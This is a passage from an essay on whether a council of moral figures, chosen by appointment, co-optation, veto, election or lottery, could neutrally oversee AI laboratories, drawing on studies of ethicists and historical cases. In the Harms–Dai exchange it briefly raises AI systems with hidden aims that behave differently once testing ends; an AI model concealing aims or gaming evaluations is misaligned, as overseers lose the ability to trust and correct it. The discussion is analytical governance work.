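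The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. The safe programme would save 200 for certain, while the risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saved nobody. Some participants read the options described by how many people would be saved, and others read the same options described by how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky option when the options described lives saved, and 79% did when they described deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect also showed it.

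The second study did not reproduce one part of the earlier finding. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect at almost the same rate whichever case came first (59% and 62%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they are still inclined to believe that enough expertise would protect someone from these effects, but they have found no evidence of it.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report results slightly more favourable to philosophers. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, the framing swayed both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But in a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards one fisherman, only laypeople changed their answers significantly when the question mentioned the death instead of the rescues. Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result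 would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even if it is real, nobody could have predicted without testing which of the five effects philosophers would resist.

A council would face the same problem when reading laboratories' reports. A laboratory could write that its filter stops 95% of fraudulent requests or that it lets through one in twenty. The members should give the same answer either way, but these experiments give little reason to expect that training in ethics would make them do so.

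### Whether ethicists behave better

A council member's knowledge of what is right would be of limited use if they didn't act on it. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) collects 17 measures of how professional ethicists behave compared with other philosophers. The researchers checked voting records, counted the cups people left behind at conferences, and sent professors emails that appeared to come from students. They also asked about donating blood, giving to charity and calling one's mother.

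Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, compared with 21.1% of 9,568 observations for other philosophers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them, so any average difference on these measures is probably tiny. Most individual measures also showed no clear difference. For example, ethicists answered 62% of the student emails and other philosophers answered 59%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

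Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports in full the survey behind several of these measures, which covered 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors from other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors from other departments. Across all the issues, the link between opinion and behaviour was about equally weak in the three groups.

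Some of these measures are poor. Ethics books went missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books, but students may have taken them. Not everyone thinks professors have a duty to join their professional association. Schwitzgebel and Rust warn that they chose what was easy to count, and that all the research at that point came from their own group. Other researchers have since repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and 368 in mainland China. In both places, ethicists again behaved much like their colleagues on most issues.

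The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence against appointing professors of ethics to a council in the expectation of steadier judgement or better conduct. They are only indirect evidence about the bishop, because universities hire ethicists for their writing, and none of these studies tested people chosen, as she was by her admirers, for their actions. She might well be conscientious in everyday matters as well as brave under a dictator. But nothing in the studies suggests that a brave person is less easily swayed by the wording of a briefing, and her supporters would need other evidence for that.

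### Aung San Suu Kyi

The available evidence on people admired for their conduct is mostly biographical. The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Aung San Suu Kyi the 1991 peace prize for her non-violent struggle for democracy and human rights in Myanmar. The country's military rulers kept her under house arrest for about 15 of the 21 years up to 2010. When The Elders launched in 2007, the organisers left an empty chair on the stage for her, and she would have been an obvious choice for any council of moral figures formed that year.

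By 2017 Aung San Suu Kyi led Myanmar's civilian government. That year, the army's operations drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. In December 2019, she travelled to The Hague to lead her country's defence. She told the judges that The Gambia had given a misleading and incomplete picture. She accepted that soldiers might have used disproportionate force in some cases, but denied any genocidal intent. In January 2020 the court unanimously ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya from genocidal acts while the case continued. The order was provisional and did not decide whether genocide had taken place.

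Her defenders can point out that she did not command the army, which had given itself a large share of power in the constitution. She may have thought that a public break would bring back military rule, and the army did seize power in 2021. But she could have stayed silent or sent a lawyer. Her critics could say that she had never shown much concern for the Rohingya, or that she put the support of Myanmar's Buddhist majority first. These explanations attribute different failings to her: poor judgement under pressure, a moral blind spot, or the wrong motives. The prize could not have ruled any of them out, because her years of house arrest tested only whether she would give in to the generals when they were her enemies.

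Her public standing was no better a guide. Large crowds in Myanmar rallied to support her before the hearing, while many of her admirers abroad were appalled. A poll of trust in her would have had opposite results in Yangon and in the refugee camps.

The single case of Aung San Suu Kyi, which is famous because her moral reputation failed, cannot show how often such reputations mislead. Desmond Tutu, another peace laureate and the first chair of The Elders, publicly urged her in 2017 to speak up for the Rohingya, so his reputation held up on the same question. Supporters of a council can also reply that Suu Kyi had a government to protect, whereas they want people with no stake. This is a fair answer for a council that only publishes opinions, but a council that could order a laboratory to stop would give its members a position to protect.

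### Five votes

If any one member may disappoint, the natural remedy is to appoint several. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to yes-or-no questions with a right answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

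If a council of five decides by majority vote and each member is right 70% of the time, all five are right in 17% of cases, exactly four in 36%, and exactly three in 31%. Any of these gives a correct majority, so the council is right 84% of the time.

The improvement depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose that in half of all cases they all follow one shared cue, such as the view of the only member who understands the technology, and that the cue is also right 70% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time, so testing them individually would not reveal a problem. But when they follow the cue, all five vote the same way, and the council is no more accurate than one member. Its overall accuracy is the average of 84% when they judge independently and 70% when they follow the cue, which is 77%. Appointing nine members would raise this only to 80%, and no number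 of extra members could raise it above 85%.

Members of such a council would probably share cues, since the obvious candidates already sit on the same panels and sign the same declarations. A briefing written by the laboratory would be another shared cue, and the framing experiments suggest that its wording could push most members in the same direction.

If the members are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment. Five independent members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and nine do so 27% of the time. People of good character can be right less than half the time on questions where their common experience misleads them. For example, members who spent their lives resisting governments might be too quick to trust a company that a government is threatening.

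All these numbers depend on someone being able to mark the answers. Engineers can test whether a filter stops 95% of fraudulent requests, but nobody has an answer key for whether it is fair to expose bank customers to more fraud so that rural clinics can make better diagnoses. If moral truth is objective, that question has a correct answer, but McGrath's problem means that we can't use it to score anyone. If the answer instead depends on which moral tradition you start from, "right 70% of the time" has no meaning until people agree on whose standard to use. Either way, nobody can know whether the bishop belongs in the calculation at 70% or at 40%.

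The theorem is more useful on a narrow question, such as whether a laboratory kept its promise to finish testing, because the promise sets the standard and later evidence may show whether the members were right. Members would need to read carefully and be willing to publish an unwelcome answer, but they would not need exceptional moral insight. The bishop's record is decent evidence that she would publish such an answer. Even if she were right, Estlund's objection implies that this alone would not entitle her to give the laboratory orders.

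### Passing the judgement to AI

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that most high-stakes decisions should eventually pass to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their values in response, because such systems could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The essay would allow the handover only after strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and after they have proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. To check their philosophical ability, it suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. But philosophers disagree with one another about the questions they would be marking, so recognising good moral judgement is as hard here as it is with the bishop. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics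 is harder to verify than many other subjects and leaves the full answer to a later essay. One practical advantage of an AI system is that researchers can give it the same case a thousand times in different orders and count how often its answer changes, but this measures only consistency, and a system can be consistently wrong. The essay also proposes requiring the leading companies' models to agree before governments hand over power, but models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be little better evidence than one model's answer.

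## How members could be chosen

Whoever chooses a council's members has to recognise good judgement in people, usually from their reputation and a few interviews. The most explicit plan for choosing members comes from Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under his plan, five stewards would direct a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) built to accept correction from the people in charge.

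Harms wrote that he would be very happy if the world's governments picked five people for this job on the basis of "wisdom and sanity", but that he doesn't trust governments to do so. The five stewards are his picture of what success might look like, but his preferred policy is to stop all research on more capable AI for now.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, replied that the plan might fail on the choice of people alone. He did not trust governments to find five people who were wise, benevolent and stable, and he was not sure he could find them himself. Harms answered that he would have a good chance, given a year, plenty of money, access to people and freedom from pressure.

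He would start by asking people he already trusts how they would run the search, and look for names that several of them suggested independently. He would then spend days with people who have a wide reputation for trustworthiness and find out how they got it. He would look for variety, because agreement among very different people is better evidence than agreement within a clique. He would favour old people who had come through intense pressure without changing deeply, could cooperate, could change their minds when they heard a good argument, and had little personal stake in the outcome.

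Dai thought this resembled verifying that an AI is safe. The examiner does not really know what wisdom is, the candidate may behave differently once the test is over, and a clever candidate can work out what the examiner wants to see. He also wanted a way to tell benevolent people from people who only act benevolently while they have little power. Aung San Suu Kyi may be an example of the second group. She won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1991, and in 2019, while leading Myanmar's civilian government, she defended the country against genocide charges at the International Court of Justice.

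Harms replied that he had no particular trick, though he could verify a certain amount of wisdom. He conceded that he probably couldn't do it reliably if people were trying to manipulate, deceive and pressure him. This is a large concession, because some candidates would certainly try these tactics to win a seat directing a superintelligence, which would be worth more than any other job in the world.

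### Screening the candidates

Suppose that one candidate in ten is trustworthy, and that a screen, such as a long interview, passes 90% of trustworthy candidates and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, the screen would pass 90 of the 100 trustworthy ones and 180 of the other 900. Screening would therefore raise the share of trustworthy candidates from 10% to only 33%.

A second, independent screen with the same error rates passes 81 of the 90 trustworthy candidates and 36 of the 180 untrustworthy ones, so 69% of those who pass are trustworthy. If the organisers pick five of them at random, the council has a trustworthy majority 83% of the time, but all five members are trustworthy only 16% of the time.

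Majority votes require at least three trustworthy members, and the council has them 83% of the time. Keeping secrets requires all five to be trustworthy, since any one member could sell a laboratory's plans to a competitor, and that happens 16% of the time. If the council required all five members to approve a dangerous step, a single trustworthy member could stop it, and the council has at least one 99.7% of the time. But the same rule would let a single untrustworthy member block a useful medicine.

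The second screen helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both interviewers rely on the same reputation, the share of remaining candidates who are trustworthy may stay close to 33%. Deception does more damage. If coaching raises an untrustworthy candidate's chance of passing each screen from 20% to 60%, two screens leave 81 trustworthy candidates and 324 untrustworthy ones. Only 20% are then trustworthy, and a council of five drawn from them has a trustworthy majority 6% of the time.

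### Who chooses the choosers

Whoever runs the screens must also be trustworthy, and so must whoever appoints them. Another participant in the discussion with Harms compared this to a matryoshka doll. Putting wise people in charge of the AI moves the problem to the next doll out, the system that picks them.

The chain of who chooses the choosers has to end somewhere, in practice either with someone who already has the power to choose, such as a company's founder or a parliament, or with a procedure such as a popular vote or a lottery. All of these can be influenced, but by different people.

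| Method | Who picks the members | Who can block a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the company | The laboratory that the council oversees | The laboratory's staff, if they protest |
| Appointment by governments | Ministers, a parliament or both | Each of them, often by delay |
| Co-optation | The sitting members | The sitting members |
| Nominating commission | A separate panel | The panel, and anyone who must confirm its choices |
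| Cross-veto | Whoever writes the list of candidates | Each rival party |
| Election | Voters | Whoever controls access to the ballot |
| Sortition | Chance, within limits that the organisers set | People who decline the invitation |

### Appointment by the overseen company

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. The members included academics, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees petitioned for her removal because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One of the academics withdrew within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

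Google presumably included James to show that the council wasn't politically one-sided, but the petitioners thought her views disqualified her from giving ethical advice. Google had picked the eight members without publishing a standard for membership, so neither side could appeal to one. The employees had no formal veto, but they could block the choice because Google needed its engineers more than it needed the council.

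A company can influence a council without appointing its friends. It can read what candidates have published and choose eminent people who already agree with it on the questions that matter most. These members may be completely sincere, and they don't have to promise anything. The company can also choose people who are too busy to read the documents. It may choose advisers in these ways, since anyone may decide whom to consult, but they are poor ways to choose people who are supposed to restrain it. Meta reduced the problem a little by having the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board help choose the other members.

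### Appointment by governments

A council appointed by a government has a better claim to legitimacy, because governments can claim to act for their citizens. But the public might also trust it less. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to set limits on AI.

The German Ethics Council is a good test of whether it helps to divide the choice of members between government and parliament. It has 26 seats and advises on ethical questions, mostly in medicine and the life sciences. The federal government proposes half the members and the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, proposes the other half. The president of the Bundestag then appoints them for four-year terms, renewable once. Members may not sit in a parliament or a government. The council is about as close as a modern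 state has come to a council of moral figures, since its members are a mix of lawyers, doctors, scientists, philosophers and theologians, including a few bishops.

Dividing the power to appoint members makes it harder for one party to pack the council, but it also lets either side delay appointments. New members normally start in April. In 2024 the Bundestag put forward 11 names in early June, but the government did not put forward its own until mid-October. Only four members were still in office by then, and at the end of September they had publicly asked the government to act. A government that disliked the council's opinions could have used the same delay to silence it without dismissing anybody. A law could prevent this by keeping members in office until their successors arrive.

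The Bundestag also rejected a doctor proposed by the far-right party AfD. A court had given him a suspended prison sentence for issuing unlawful mask exemptions. His seat stayed empty, leaving the council with 25 members. In this case the power to block helped screen nominees, but a majority could also use it against anyone with unpopular opinions.

It is harder to decide which governments should choose an AI council's members. If only the United States appointed them, China would have little reason to trust them. No single government chose the members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI; the Secretary-General recommended them and the General Assembly appointed them. But when states appoint members together, each may accept another's weak candidate to get its own accepted.

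### Co-optation

If neither companies nor governments are fit to choose, the sitting members could choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This method protects the council from outside pressure once the first members have been appointed. Members who have worked with a candidate may also know things about her that an interview would not reveal.

But the founders' mistakes can last a long time. In the screening example, even the honest version with two independent screens produces an untrustworthy majority 17% of the time, and under co-optation that majority picks the replacements. A trustworthy council has a milder version of this problem. People tend to see good judgement in those who agree with them, so its members' mistakes would become less independent over time.

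A council that chooses its own members can still need an outsider to step in when they stop trusting one another. The Swedish Academy, which awards the Nobel Prize in Literature, has chosen its own members for life since the eighteenth century. In 2018 its members fell out over how to deal with accusations of sexual assault against one member's husband. So many withdrew that the Academy no longer had the 12 active members it needed to elect new ones, and its statutes did not allow anyone to resign and free a seat. The King of Sweden, its patron, had to change the rules, and the Academy postponed that year's prize.

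### A nominating commission

A nominating commission is a panel whose only job is to find or vet members for another body. Its members do not take the seats themselves, so they have less reason to want a weak council. They can also spend longer on each candidate than a minister would.

Ukraine tried a version of this in 2021, when it created an Ethics Council to vet candidates for the High Council of Justice, the body that helps to appoint and discipline the country's judges. The judges' own governing council nominated three of the Ethics Council's first members, all serving or retired Ukrainian judges. International donors nominated the other three, who were a retired British judge, a retired American judge and a former prosecutor-general of Estonia. Approving a candidate took four of the six votes, but if the foreigners and the Ukrainians split three to three, the foreigners' decision prevailed.

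Supporters of a neutral AI council would probably like this design because it gives the casting vote to respected outsiders with nothing to gain. By November 2022, the Ethics Council had considered 83 candidates. It passed 27 and rejected 33, and the other 23 withdrew, 17 of them after their interviews. Some of those who withdrew may have expected to fail, so the vetting may have removed more unsuitable people than the 33 who were rejected.

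Three Ukrainian anti-corruption groups nevertheless attacked its decisions of June 2022. They alleged that some of the people it approved had broken asset-declaration rules and persecuted whistleblowers. They were also angry that it had rejected Larysa Golnyk, a judge known for exposing corruption. Oleg Sukhov, a journalist at the Kyiv Independent, suggested that the foreign members did not understand Ukraine's institutions, had too little contact with anti-corruption groups and let local insiders manipulate them. Under the voting rule, the three Ukrainian members could not have approved anybody on their own, so the foreign members share responsibility for the disputed approvals.

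The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, judged the Ethics Council's work favourably that October, and the ambassadors of the G7 countries congratulated it. The praise may have been deserved, since watchdogs sometimes expect too much and a vetting panel can only choose from the people who apply. But the outsiders were invited because of their distance, which also made them depend on other people's accounts of who was honest. Moral figures choosing AI overseers would similarly depend on people in the industry.

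The regress is clear in this case because the judges' governing council, which had an interest in the outcome, chose half of the commission, and foreign donors chose the other half.

### Cross-veto by rival parties

Under a cross-veto, each rival can strike out the candidates it distrusts most. Suppose a list has 21 names, and the United States, China and the laboratories as a group may each remove four. At least nine people remain, which is enough for a council.

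This method makes it harder for a candidate to get through by winning over only one side. In the screening example, American and Chinese investigators would look hard for different faults and would not share notes, so their screens would be closer to independent than two interviews by friends of the same founder.

But rivals remove the people who threaten them, and those people may be honest. A laboratory would use its four vetoes on its four most effective critics. The remaining candidates may be decent people who have never taken a firm public position on anything, which is a weak qualification for a moral figure. The method also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of candidates.

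The 1981 selection of the UN Secretary-General shows how unlimited vetoes can lead to a compromise candidate. China vetoed Kurt Waldheim sixteen times when he sought a third term, while the United States repeatedly vetoed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. Both men eventually stood aside, and the Security Council settled on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, a Peruvian diplomat acceptable to all the permanent members. They had not chosen him for his strength, but a compromise candidate isn't necessarily weak. Pérez de Cuéllar did the job well, and in 1988 he helped arrange the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq.

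### Election

Electing members would answer the objection that nobody voted for the council, but it would also change who was willing to serve. A retired bishop who would accept an invitation might refuse to run if she had to raise money, attack opponents and simplify her views for voters.

Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont state legislator, argues in Qubit's Hungarian article *Létezik demokrácia választás nélkül?* ("Can democracy exist without elections?", 2026) that elections favor narcissists and people willing to lie, and that candidates need free time, money and connections before they start. His claim about narcissists is more a politician's impression than a measurement, but the barriers to entry are clear. An AI company could pay for a friendly candidate's advertising, perhaps through a group with a reassuring name.

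Voters may also pay little attention. In 2012, when England and Wales first elected commissioners to oversee their police forces, only about 15% of the electorate voted. With turnout that low, an organised minority can decide the result. A worldwide election would be harder still, since many governments do not hold free elections.

Harms fears that even a large majority of humanity would be too foolish to direct a superintelligence, so he prefers a small group chosen for its wisdom. He still faces the question of who would choose the group.

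### Sortition

Sortition, or selection by lottery, leaves almost no role for a selector. Nobody can campaign for a place, and a laboratory cannot cultivate future members because it doesn't know who they will be. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemNext to promote citizens' assemblies, says in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that members who don't face re-election have no campaign donors to please, so lobbyists have less to offer them. Organisers had held more than 700 citizens' assemblies in over 50 countries by 2023, according to The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*.

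A lottery has the drawback that it doesn't select for wisdom. It also works badly for very small bodies. If nine members are chosen by simple lottery, a group making up 10% of the population will have no members 39% of the time. With 100 members, this almost never happens. Because sortition selects many ordinary people instead of a few exceptional ones, it is more an alternative to a council of moral figures than a way of filling one.

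#### A witness that rivals could believe

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Andrew Sorota. Their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the idea to the speed of AI development. It appeared eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Landemore and Tang ask why agreement between executives doesn't end the race.

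Landemore and Tang argue that two races support each other. American laboratories compete at home and defend this by saying that China will win if they slow down. The American and Chinese governments both fear being the first to hold back. Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt, and they deny that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he doubts the others.

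Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which beats racing only when *p* is above 75%. A country with that much confidence in its rival would slow down without being forced.

Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would help with verification. But the laboratories hire those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured by their reports. For the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent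 of laboratories and national governments.

The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing while the rival holds back is worth 5, because the lead brings lasting dominance, then a country that is certain its rival will wait has even more reason to race, and even the most credible witness would not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but an assembly would first have to persuade the governments of this.

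An assembly also couldn't inspect a data centre itself. It would rely on evaluators for the facts and lend its credibility to their report. Still, rival states would have less reason to distrust an assembly than a council of famous people. A Chinese official could suspect any famous person of sympathy with the West, but nobody would have picked the assembly's members for their views.

Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, set out a larger process in three stages. First, AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and draft a short statement of principles within months. Then people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, national and local assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would lead to a global assembly, convened by the UN, that could ratify,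 amend or replace the draft.

The resulting document would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the declaration, but campaigners and governments cite it against those who break it. Landemore admits that many signatories violate it daily. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips, so the document would be more than advisory.

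#### What governments did with the results

Landemore cites the assemblies in Ireland and France as evidence that the method works. Ireland is the stronger example. Its Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 consisted of 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population, with a Supreme Court judge as chair. They spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. In April 2017, 87% of them voted against keeping the ban in full, and 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee reviewed their work and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban, and parliament then legalised abortion on request in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy.

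An earlier Irish convention, with 66 citizens and 33 politicians, recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. But in March 2024, voters rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care by large margins. Both were based on an assembly's recommendations on gender equality, though the government had changed the wording. After studying a question for months, randomly chosen members may no longer think like the public they came from.

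France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members. President Macron asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 while treating people fairly, and he promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They produced 149 in June 2020. He rejected three almost at once, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and the government weakened others before they became law in 2021. The members later graded the government's response, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

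Belgium has gone furthest in making assemblies permanent. Its German-speaking region has had a standing citizens' council since 2019, and the Brussels parliament regularly brings together 45 citizens and 15 legislators, as Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) reports. Yet Internazionale notes that such assemblies depend on politicians for funding and status, and that their proposals are often not binding. In Ireland, an assembly's proposal led to constitutional change because the government called a referendum and voters approved it. A global assembly on AI would have no single government that could call a referendum on its proposals.

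#### Competence, organisers and scale

The Irish and French members did not understand constitutional law or carbon accounting at first, but they had months to learn and made usable proposals. This suggests that ordinary people's lack of knowledge about AI need not disqualify them if they have enough time to learn. An assembly could not learn in a weekend whether a laboratory's tests for dangerous behaviour are any good.

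An assembly might do better with questions that require less technical knowledge and less speed. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards judge whether institutions had acted legitimately. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how AI models should behave, from a pool of submissions. Developers who wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three.

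The influence of organisers is harder to deal with. Frazier's council members would receive three months of briefing before their two-year terms, and AI experts in government and industry would compile the material. Those experts could influence the outcome without misleading anyone, by choosing how much attention to give each risk. In the first stage of Landemore's plan, the companies being overseen would use their own models to run the consultation. She acknowledges that such models are not neutral, citing an Economist investigation that found their values are often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries.

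Outsiders can also try to influence the members. The forum post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* advised anyone who ended up taking part to coordinate with experts on "the pro-safety side". The advice may be well meant, but a laboratory's lobbyist could write the same post for the other side. The lottery can also go wrong. In 2018 the Irish assembly had to remove seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them by telephone through personal contacts.

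People can also refuse to take part. When the organisers of the United Kingdom's climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households in 2019, fewer than 2,000 people offered to join. Organisers can correct for age, sex and region, but less easily for volunteers having more free weekends and more interest in politics than other people.

The last difficulty is scale, since assemblies have usually had only tens or hundreds of members. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks AI tools could relax this limit by processing many more people's contributions. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that the European Union has already brought together about 2,000 randomly selected people in ten panels. It proposes parallel juries on different parts of the AI problem, with another jury to settle conflicts between them. But the EU panels had support from institutions that every member state recognises.

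There is no list of the world's inhabitants from which to draw members at random. In 2021 the organisers of a 100-member Global Assembly on climate drew random points on a population map and asked local organisations to recruit people near them, which gave those organisations a good deal of discretion. By 2025 a permanent successor was being set up, with climate as its first subject (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). In a country with an authoritarian government, local organisations might recruit only people the authorities approve of. Allocating 100 seats by population would give about 18 to India, 17 to China and only 4 to the United States, where most of the leading AI laboratories are. This may be fair, but it would make an American government less likely to accept the assembly's verdict.

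Some critics would object even if all of this worked. The Nation's reviewer argues that replacing elections with lotteries would take power from ordinary voters as well as politicians, since nearly everyone would lose their vote and never get a seat. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to sortition and deliberation and should instead study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An advisory assembly that sits alongside elected governments mostly avoids the first criticism. The second is harder to answer, because the assembly's members disperse and other people have to keep up the pressure.

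#### A lottery for the choosers

A lottery could also pick the people who choose the council's members. The Republic of Venice used lotteries this way from 1268 to elect its doge, or head of state. Its Great Council drew 30 of its own members by lot and reduced them to nine by a second lot. The nine chose 40 people, a lot reduced the 40 to 12, and the 12 chose 25. Lots and votes continued to alternate until a final group of 41 elected the doge. This meant that a family that wanted to buy the result could not tell whom to bribe until very late.

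The same idea could protect a search like Harms's from some of the people who would try to corrupt it. A random panel of citizens could choose a nominating commission from a long list, and another random panel could accept or reject the commission's nominees. A dishonest candidate would then have to deceive a commission whose members nobody could predict, and then convince a panel of strangers. This would not make anyone better at recognising wisdom, and someone would still have to decide who was eligible for the lottery, which in Venice was open only to men from noble families.

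## Whether such a council could be neutral

Careful selection might find nine people with nothing to gain from AI, but they would still have opinions about right and wrong. "Neutral" can mean three different things:

- Disinterest: members have no stake, so they gain and lose nothing whichever way they decide.
- Even-handedness: members apply the same procedure to every party, with the same rules of evidence, deadlines and chance to reply.
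- Moral neutrality: members' decisions favour no moral outlook over others that affected people hold.

A football referee can have no stake in the result and treat both teams equally, and she doesn't need to be morally neutral because both teams accepted the rules before the match. A council's members would have to supply their own standard for judging cases where no rule exists yet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has built a model that designs medicines. If it waits a year for more safety tests, 50,000 patients will die whom the medicines would have saved. Releasing the model now carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses it to design a disease that kills a billion people, and the tests would remove that risk. Releasing now would therefore cause 100,000 deaths on average, twice as many as waiting, so a council that counts expected deaths would recommend the delay.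 If the chance were below 1 in 20,000, it would recommend release.

But counting expected deaths is a moral position, and many thoughtful people reject it. One member might hold that patients who are already ill have a stronger claim than people who will probably never be in danger. Another might think it worse to help cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent ordinary deaths. Someone who also counts the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing might want the delay even if the risk were one in a million. All of them could be disinterested and even-handed. Declining to answer would not make them morally neutral either, because the laboratory would then go ahead.

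People are already having a version of this argument. In *AIPolitics 17*, Saunders compares Pope Leo's warnings about concentrated AI power with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls preventing AI that could have saved lives "a form of murder". Saunders points out that neither man weighs the harm that worries the other.

AI companies face the same difficulty when they decide how their models should talk about morality. According to Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align its models with any one tradition, and that it has consulted more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The anthropologist Webb Keane objects that treating religions as sources of rules to extract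 already favours scriptural ones, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that mixing traditions makes sense of none of them.

Averaging would work badly on a council too. If half the members want to release the medical model today and the other half want two years of tests, a one-year delay might lead to patients' deaths and still not be long enough to finish the tests.

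### Answers to moral disagreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls looked for principles that people with different moral and religious views could each accept for their own reasons. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic may support religious freedom because she believes faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because he believes the state should not interfere with belief.

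*Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this type of argument about superintelligence. It argues that the question of whose values an AI should follow can wait, because hardly anyone wants all life on Earth destroyed and that is enough to justify an international ban on building superintelligence. The consensus on extinction is real, but it supports a ban only for people who also accept the argument's premise that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of that at one in a million can agree that extinction would be terrible and still oppose the ban.

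The council would face the same limit with the medical model. Its members all agree that patients matter and that a billion deaths would be a catastrophe, so they would reject a laboratory's request to skip testing just to beat a competitor. But they have no agreed way to weigh deaths that are certain against a small risk of many more. This is probably the kind of disagreement Rawls expected among reasonable people, who can recognise the same considerations and weigh them differently.

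In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued for finding fair principles that people can endorse despite their disagreements, rather than trying to identify the one true morality. Like Estlund, he thought being right would not entitle anyone to impose their view on others. He considered three ways to find fair principles: a global overlapping consensus, perhaps built on human rights; methods for combining people's views, such as voting; and Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be.

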